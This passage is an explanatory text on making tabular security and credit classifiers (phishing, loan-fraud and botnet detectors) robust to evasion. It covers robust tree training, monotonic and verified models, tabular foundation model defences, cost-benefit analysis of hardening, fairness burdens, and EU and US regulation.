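*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Yizheng Chen, Shiqi Wang and colleagues, 2021) changes how the training program picks each test in a tree. An ordinary program picks the test that best separates the two classes, while this one also accounts for which malicious rows an attacker could move to the other side with little effort.

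In a made-up example, the training data contain 100 phishing and 100 legitimate URLs, and the classifier can separate them by URL length or by domain age.

| Test | Phishing caught | Legitimate passed | Phishing that can cheaply cross | Correct before attack | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address longer than 53 characters | 90 | 90 | 40 | 180 | 140 |
| Domain less than 30 days old | 80 | 90 | 5 | 170 | 165 |

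An ordinary program would use length, which gives 180 correct answers when nobody attacks. A program designed to withstand attacks would use domain age instead, which gives ten fewer correct answers under the same conditions.

One defence lets the defender set separate costs for raising and lowering each feature, to reflect differences in difficulty that a single distance budget can't represent. A phisher can easily make an address longer, for example, but can't make a new domain older. In a test on Twitter spam, this method raised the cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of the baseline. It was also more accurate and had fewer false alarms than an earlier robust method that gave every feature the same budget.

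The protection depends on how well the defender estimates the costs. If phishers can buy old domains in bulk for a few dollars each, far more than five of the 80 can cross the second split.

### Monotonic models and verified properties

A monotonic model's score can move in only one direction as a feature increases. If the score is monotonic in feature j, then for any two rows that differ only in that feature,

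x_j ≤ x′_j implies h(x) ≤ h(x′).

If a classifier's score never falls when certain features increase, an attacker who can only add to those features cannot lower the score. Common programs for boosted trees can enforce this constraint during training by rejecting any split that would violate it.

Monotonicity suits botnet traffic well because an operator can easily add connections but can't remove those the bot needs. The FENCE attack evaded a neural network by adding connections. To stop it, the defender has to constrain the score in the right direction for each feature. New connections can raise a port's total and maximum but can also lower its minimum, so the score should never fall when a total or maximum rises or when a minimum drops.

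Monotonicity gives less protection when a feature is a ratio. If a model is monotonic in the share of a page's links that lead to other sites, a phisher can still lower the score by adding invisible internal links. A model that used the number of external links would resist this, because adding internal links doesn't change that number.

The drawback of a monotonic model is that added material can't count as evidence of innocence. A long-established shop can't improve its score with the hundreds of internal links it may have, nor can a busy office computer with the thousands of harmless connections it may open. An attacker can also respond by doing less, for example by spreading a bot's connections over a longer period so that each one-minute row shows fewer of them.

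A monotonic credit-scoring model doesn't stop applicants from lying. Lenders usually want higher income never to raise the estimated risk, and an applicant exploits this rule by overstating income.

#### Proving that a property holds for every row

Adversarial training gives evidence about the rows that researchers attacked. A verified property covers every possible row, including those from phishing campaigns that don't exist yet. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers that provably satisfy such properties. Besides monotonicity, these include:

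- **Stability:** changing one cheap feature can move the score only by a limited amount.
- **High confidence:** if the model is very sure that a case is malicious, no change to a cheap feature can reverse the verdict.
- **Redundancy:** an attacker has to change features from more than one group to reverse a confident verdict.

If stability limits the effect of any one easily changed feature on the score to 0.1, and pages scoring above 0.5 are flagged, a phisher can't get a page that scores 0.65 past the classifier by changing one such feature. Changing two might still work.

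Training alternates between two steps. The first adds rules to make the classifier more accurate. In the second, a solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates a required property. If it finds one, the program adjusts the classifier to remove that counterexample and runs the solver again. When the solver proves that no counterexample remains, the property holds for all possible inputs.

A classifier of Twitter spam accounts that satisfied five properties at once had 5.4% lower recall and a 0.1% higher false-positive rate than an ordinary XGBoost model that satisfied none of them. It would therefore miss roughly 50 more of every 1,000 spam accounts, even if none of them tried to evade it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many spammers would have adapted to evade the ordinary model.

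If a classifier is proved to resist a set of changes, no search, however clever, can find a change in that set that evades it. Simonetto and colleagues therefore go too far when they call defences based on adversarial training the only reliable ones against evasion. But the proof covers only that set, so it offers no protection if an attacker can change a feature that the defender classed as hard to change.

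### Tabular foundation models

Developers train a tabular foundation model once, on large numbers of artificial tables. A lender or security team can then use it without training it on their own data. They supply labelled examples, called the context, along with the new rows, and the model classifies the new rows by relating them to the examples.

Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with a context of up to 10,000 rows. The attacker could see both the model and its context. The researchers left out CTU-13 because its 756 columns exceed the models' limit of 500.

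They compared two defences. One adjusts the model's parameters, as ordinary adversarial training does. The other leaves the parameters alone and changes the context:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as the context.
3. Replace those rows with the altered versions, keeping their true labels.
4. Repeat with the other parts, for up to 20 rounds, always starting each attack from the original rows.

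The resulting context contains altered phishing pages labelled "phishing", so a new altered page is more likely to resemble one of them. The figures below are recall in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Before attack | CAA, no defence | CAA, adjusted parameters | CAA, altered context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
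| URL | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| URL | TabICL | 96.7 | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |

Changing the context worked much better than changing the parameters. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on context than on parameters when they take on a new task.

They also conclude that the most robust specialised networks still do better than TabICL. On phishing URLs, those networks do better only on recall. In their results, the share of legitimate addresses that TabICL flags rises from about 4% to 6% with the altered context. After adversarial training, STG catches 90.0% of attacked addresses but flags 22% of legitimate ones, and TabNet flags 59%. The networks that flag under 10% of legitimate addresses catch between 56% and 70% of attacked ones, and all of them catch fewer than TabICL. TabICL would be the better choice for most mail filters.

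On loans, the altered context is less competitive. TabPFNv2 catches 41.2% of attacked defaulters and flags about 31% of good borrowers, while RLN catches 63.0% and flags about 39%. The paper gives STG's catch rate as 81.5% in its introduction but 13.4% in its results table. The higher figure is close to the 81.2% that *TabularBench* reports for STG with CTGAN data, and that version flags about 58% of good borrowers.

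#### A defence that only works against its own attack

Djilani and colleagues also built an altered context using only CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA. On phishing URLs, TabPFNv2 then detected 94.7% of the pages altered by CAPGD but only 25.9% of those altered by the full CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Testing against CAPGD alone would therefore make the defence look much more effective than it is.

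The defence based on CAA could have a similar undiscovered gap. Both undefended models' recall on phishing URLs fell by more than half when the genetic search ran for 200 generations instead of 50. The tests of the defended models ran the search for only 100 generations, so a longer search might lower their scores too.

### Defences outside the model

A bank or security team can also make evasion harder without changing the model.

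| Defence | What it stops | How an adaptive attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| Validity checks | Rows whose columns contradict each other | Repairs dependent features during the search |
| Limits on queries | Attacks that learn from many attempts | Uses many accounts, or searches on a substitute model |
| Features that are costly to fake | Cheap edits to a page or form | Buys or steals a good history |
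| Human review | Changes that look odd to a person | Keeps changes plausible, or pushes the score out of the range that people review |
| Retraining | Repeats of known evasions | Switches methods before the next update |

#### Validity checks

Checking that each loan's instalment matches the instalment formula almost never rejects a genuine loan. The check stops attackers who don't know the formula, but not those who correct each row to satisfy it while searching for an evasion. Checks for unusual values are less useful. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, clipping extreme values gave no reliable protection.

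Strict rules can also turn away real customers, as those CaFA learned from a bank's data would have done. A lender should therefore reject a row automatically only when it breaks a rule that must always hold, such as an arithmetic one, and should look more closely at rows that break other rules.

#### Limits on queries

MOEVA's standard run scores about 10,000 rows for each record it attacks. If a system allowed five attempts a day per account, that would take 2,000 days with one account but only two days with 1,000 stolen accounts. Such limits therefore work best when accounts are expensive and the defender can recognise nearly identical requests from different accounts. The defender can also make each attempt less informative by returning a verdict without a score or by delaying the answer.

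None of this stops an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, loans altered to fool VIME cut XGBoost's recall from 67.9% to 10.2%. That was as low as a direct attack on XGBoost took it, though the attacker never queried XGBoost. The same loans cut STG's recall only from 66.0% to 62.1%.

Those substitutes had access to the target's training data, which a real attacker often lacks. The target's recall fell to 9.2% when the attacker had the exact TabPFNv2 context, and to 32.6% when the attacker had to build one from other loans of the same kind. Keeping the data secret therefore weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

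#### Features that are costly to fake

Relying on domain age, verified income or a long payment history makes a classifier harder to evade. Kireev and colleagues showed experimentally that this defence works only if the features an attacker can't change predict well on their own.

A phisher can get around checks on domain age and page rank by hacking an old site, and a loan fraudster can build a synthetic identity over several years. Both methods are slower and more expensive than typing a different number. The rule also penalises honest newcomers, because a new business has a young domain and a young borrower has a short credit history.

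#### Human review

A human reviewer can notice things that the classifier doesn't measure, such as a declared salary that doesn't fit the job. But review teams are small and usually see only the cases that the classifier scores as suspicious, so an attacker who lowers the score far enough avoids review.

Reviewing a random sample of approved cases can catch fraud that evades the classifier, because an attacker can't lower the chance of selection by changing the score. If a lender checks 1% of approvals, a ring with 100 fraudulent loans has a 63% chance that at least one is reviewed, compared with 1% for a fraudster with a single loan. The reviewer would still have to recognise the fraud. At ten minutes per review, checking 1% of 100,000 approvals would take about 167 hours.

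#### Retraining

Retraining can stop an attacker from using the same trick for long, but only if the defender discovers it, and the time this takes varies greatly between domains. Phishing reports can arrive within hours, which is too late to block the reported page but soon enough to help catch the next one from the same kit. A lender may not discover that a borrower misled its model until the borrower defaults months later, and botnet traffic that evades a classifier may never be discovered.

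Updating a tabular foundation model could be faster, because a security team can add newly confirmed cases to the context without retraining the model. But the context has limited room, so each new example may push out an old one. If a defender drops old evasions from the context or the training data to make room for recent ones, an attacker can go back to a method that used to work.

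## Why does robustness matter to institutions and the people they judge?

When a classifier misses a phishing page, a fraudulent loan or an infected computer, or flags someone innocent, much of the harm can fall on people who had no say in choosing the classifier. An institution that considers only its own losses may therefore choose too little protection, or too much.

### How a missed case becomes a loss

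A phishing page that gets past a filter only causes harm once someone types a password into it. The thief can then sell the password, empty an account, or watch the victim's email for an invoice and forward a copy with different bank details. In the last case, the person who loses money may never have seen the phishing page.

A lender can recover fraud losses by charging other borrowers more. Suppose it makes one-year loans of $10,000 and gets nothing back from a borrower who defaults. To cover its costs, it has to collect 5% more in total than it lends. If 2% of borrowers default, it has to charge 7.1% interest. If evasion raises the default rate to 3%, it has to charge 8.2%, and each honest borrower pays about $110 more. If competitors don't have the same losses, the lender may be unable to raise its rates, in which case its shareholders bear the loss.

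Botnets do much of their damage outside the networks they infect. An infected camera may help flood a website with traffic or relay a fraudster's connection to a bank without its owner noticing. A network operator that fails to detect the infection suffers little of this damage, so it has less reason than the victims do to pay for a better detector.

### What the official loss figures count

| What the figure covers | Year | Losses |
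|---|---|---|
| All internet crime reported to the FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion |
| – Business email compromise, such as altered invoices | 2025 | $3.05 billion |
| – Phishing and spoofing | 2025 | $215.8 million |
| – Botnets | 2025 | $13.9 million |
| UK payments made without the customer's authority | 2025 | £703.4 million |
| UK payments that customers made because a fraudster deceived them | 2025 | £576.4 million |
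| All payment fraud in the European Economic Area | 2024 | €4.2 billion |
| Payment card fraud worldwide | 2024 | $33.4 billion |

The American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public. The British figures come from UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body. The European total is from the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), and Zeng and colleagues cite the worldwide total. The figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

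None of them measures losses due to classifier evasion. To measure those losses, investigators would have to know whether a classifier had scored each case, whether the criminal had changed something that lowered the score, and whether the crime would have failed without that change.

The figures are also a poor guide to the three kinds of attacker. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so when a stolen password leads to an altered invoice, the loss may be counted under business email compromise rather than phishing. The average loss per complaint was about $123,000 for business email compromise and about $1,100 for phishing. The phishing category also includes phone calls and text messages, some of which involve no URL. The botnet total comes from only 715 complaints, and most owners of infected devices probably never file one. False loan applications have no separate category,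 and a lender may record the loss as an ordinary default.

British banks also prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance. If that sum and the £703.4 million lost cover everything criminals attempted, the banks stopped about 70% by value, and each percentage point less would have added £24 million to losses. That rate reflects all the banks' controls together, so it does not show the recall of any one classifier. The number of attempts is also unknown, because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts a case only if someone lost money.

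The share of fraud losses that customers bear varies widely. British banks refund almost all unauthorised fraud but reimbursed only 61% of what customers lost in payments they were tricked into making. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority. A bank gains more from a robust classifier if it has to refund its customers.

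### When hardening pays

A defender can estimate whether a more robust model is worth its cost. In an example with invented numbers, a bank screens 100,000 legitimate payments and 1,000 fraudulent ones a year, and each fraud it misses costs $5,000. The bank can keep its ordinary model or switch to a hardened one with a stricter threshold.

| | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall without an attack | 90% | 90% |
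| Recall under attack | 50% | 75% |
| Honest payments flagged | 2,000 | 5,000 |

If every fraudster used the attack, the ordinary model would miss 500 frauds instead of 100, and the 400 extra misses would cost the bank $2 million a year. The hardened model would miss 250, saving $1.25 million of that.

The hardened model also raises 3,000 more false alarms. If each costs the bank $100 in staff time and lost business, that comes to $300,000. Training and testing the model add $75,000 a year, for a total of $375,000.

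The saving depends on how many fraudsters actually use the attack. If a is their share of all fraudsters, hardening pays when

a × N × (r₂ − r₁) × L > F × c + K,

where N is the number of frauds, r₁ and r₂ are the two models' recall under attack, L is the loss per missed fraud, F is the number of extra false alarms, c is the cost of each and K is the yearly cost of the hardened model. Here the left side is $1.25 million × a and the right side is $375,000, so hardening pays if more than 30% of fraudsters use the attack.

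That break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| One change to the example | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| A false alarm costs the bank $20 instead of $100 | 11% |
| The bank also counts $50 of inconvenience to the customer per false alarm | 42% |
| There are 500 frauds a year instead of 1,000 | 60% |
| Later checks recover 60% of the money from missed frauds | 75% |
| Customers bear 85% of the losses | Never pays |

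In the last case, hardening would save customers and the bank the same total as before, but the bank's own share would be at most $187,500, half of what hardening would cost it.

The bank doesn't know what share of fraudsters use the attack, but it can make a rough estimate. If that share is a, the ordinary model should miss 100 + 400a frauds a year. If customers later report 220 missed frauds, a is about 30%. The estimate will be too high if the extra misses have another cause, such as a new kind of fraud that the model would have missed anyway.

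### When other layers limit the damage

Evading a classifier does less damage if the attacker still has to get past other defenses. Suppose a phishing attack has to pass a URL filter, a login check and a payment monitor, each of which misses 20% of attacks. If the three fail independently, 0.8% of attacks succeed. If an evasion technique raises the URL filter's miss rate to 80%, the overall success rate rises to 3.2%, which is four times as high but still low.

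Far more attacks succeed if one trick defeats two layers. If the phisher persuades the customer to complete the login check for them, that check stops nothing, and 16% of attacks succeed. EvilTokens worked roughly this way, by having victims enter a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page.

Banks in the European Economic Area generally have to ask for two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone. The European Banking Authority found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require this. The second proof probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because payments abroad differ in other ways too. The benefit of a second proof was less clear for credit transfers, where fraudsters often trick customers into approving the payment themselves.

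The overdraft model at BGL BNP Paribas had no such backup, because nobody reviewed the requests it approved. Without such review, a cap on the amount serves as a second layer. A lender that offers new customers at most $500 can lose no more than $500 to each successful evasion. For botnets, the second layer may be the owner of another network, who complains about traffic from the infected machine.

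### Who bears the burden of stricter rules

A lender that expects applicants to inflate their records can set a higher threshold, but honest applicants then have to inflate theirs too. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli, John Miller and colleagues measure the social burden, the average amount qualified people would have to spend to get a favourable decision. They prove that, under their assumptions, a lender that makes its decisions more accurate by guarding against gaming also raises the social burden.

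The increase can be larger for some groups than others. In the savings example from the section on credit scoring, the lender wants to approve people with at least $5,000 of their own, approval is worth $200 to each applicant, and applicants can borrow money for a few days to make their savings look larger. Suppose there are two groups of 500 people, each with savings spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. People in group A can borrow from relatives at 5 cents per dollar, so they will borrow as much as $4,000. People in group B use short-term loans that cost 20 cents per dollar, so they will borrow at most $1,000.

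| Threshold | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people refused | Social burden, A | Social burden, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 150, all in A | 0 | $5 | $20 |
| $7,000 | 100, all in A | 50, all in B | $20 | $80 |
| $9,000 | 0 | 150, all in B | $80 | $320 |

No single threshold is right for both groups. Each of the three thresholds in the table produces 150 mistakes, but a lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan. If a default costs $1,000 and a good loan earns $100, the mistakes cost the lender $150,000 at the lowest threshold and $15,000 at the highest. The lender will therefore choose the highest threshold, $9,000, and refuse 150 people in group B who would have repaid.

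In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019), Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan prove that when one group pays more than another to change its features, the decision-maker's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects some members of the other. They also show that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can help the decision-maker while leaving both groups worse off. This can happen because the subsidy makes it worthwhile to set a stricter rule, which both groups then spend more to satisfy.

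Both papers are mainly theoretical. Milli and colleagues add a case study with American credit scores, in which the gap in burden between Black and white borrowers grew as the lender guarded more against gaming. The study used real scores but assumed how hard they were to raise, so it doesn't show how much any actual lender's rules burdened these borrowers.

The lender can reasonably reply that if it ignored gaming and kept the threshold at $5,000, it would approve 250 people who wouldn't repay, 200 of them in group A. At $1,000 per default, that would cost $250,000, which it would have to recover from other borrowers, including the qualified people in group B. Default also harms the borrowers themselves, who may lose access to credit for years. If the groups follow race or sex, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids an American lender from giving each group its own threshold.

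Better information would ease this conflict more than any choice of threshold. If the lender checked each applicant's average balance over a year, a threshold near $5,000 would work for both groups. But the check would cost money and require more effort from applicants, and people with short banking histories may be unable to pass it.

People who don't deal with the institution can bear a similar burden. When a mail filter wrongly blocks a small website, the site's owner usually has no contract with the filter's maker and may not find out why customers stopped arriving.

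### What the law requires

#### The EU's robustness duty

The EU's AI Act applies its main technical requirements to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Phishing filters aren't on the list, and a botnet detector used only for cybersecurity generally isn't covered either.

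Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's guide to the text, *Article 15*, lists adversarial examples among the attacks developers must guard against. Other articles require developers to test their systems against metrics defined in advance and to tell users what level of robustness the tests covered.

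The law therefore requires credit-scoring models to resist evasion, although there is little evidence of deliberate attacks on them, and leaves out the fraud, phishing and botnet detectors that criminals try to evade every day. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair decisions, since wrongly refusing someone a loan can do more harm than a bank stopping a payment for an hour. The requirement doesn't imply that evasion is most common in credit scoring.

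Article 15 doesn't prescribe an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the European Commission a role in developing ways to measure robustness, but until those methods exist, a lender has wide discretion in how it tests robustness. Zeng and colleagues found that the same loan model can look safe or vulnerable depending on the test, so a lender could choose the test with the better result. For credit scoring, the developer also carries out the formal compliance assessment itself.

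The cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the EU AI Act concerns unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It isn't clear that this includes a borrower who overstates their income, since borrowers are entitled to submit applications, although the same paragraph mentions "model evasion". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also finds shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

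These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for credit scoring and the rest of Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use before that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A bank could therefore keep an untested model for years, and might hesitate to harden it if the new design would bring it under the Act. The wording doesn't make clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

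The duties fall mainly on the provider. A bank that develops a model for its own use counts as a provider under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A bank that buys a model is a deployer and has lighter duties.

#### American model-risk guidance

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it applies to statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It therefore covers an ordinary credit-scoring or fraud classifier, but not a language model that reviews suspicious payments.

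The guidance describes several kinds of testing, none of them adversarial. They include tests on data from outside the training sample or from a later period, comparisons with other methods, and checks of predictions against real outcomes. Tests on past applicants can't show how future ones will respond to a new model, because past applicants could have adapted only to the old one. Checking outcomes can reveal evasion, but only after it has happened. A bank could reasonably treat evasion as one of the limitations that the guidance encourages it to identify, but nothing requires it to test its model with an attack.

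The guidance isn't enforceable either, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announces that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, which could lead to more specific advice.

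Banks often buy models from vendors that keep the code and training data secret. The Federal Reserve still expects a bank to validate such a model and monitor its results. The bank could test the model's robustness with a black-box attack if its contract allows enough queries.

#### Explaining refusals

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, even when the decision comes from a complex model. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2025, in a case involving the credit-reference company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people subject to an automated credit decision can ask for an intelligible account of how it used their data, and that providing the formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against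 the person's interest in an explanation.

None of these rules requires adversarial testing, but they limit how far a lender can rely on secrecy for protection. A lender that has to give reasons can also use them to design a test in which a search program changes the fields that appear most often in refusal letters and that the lender doesn't verify.
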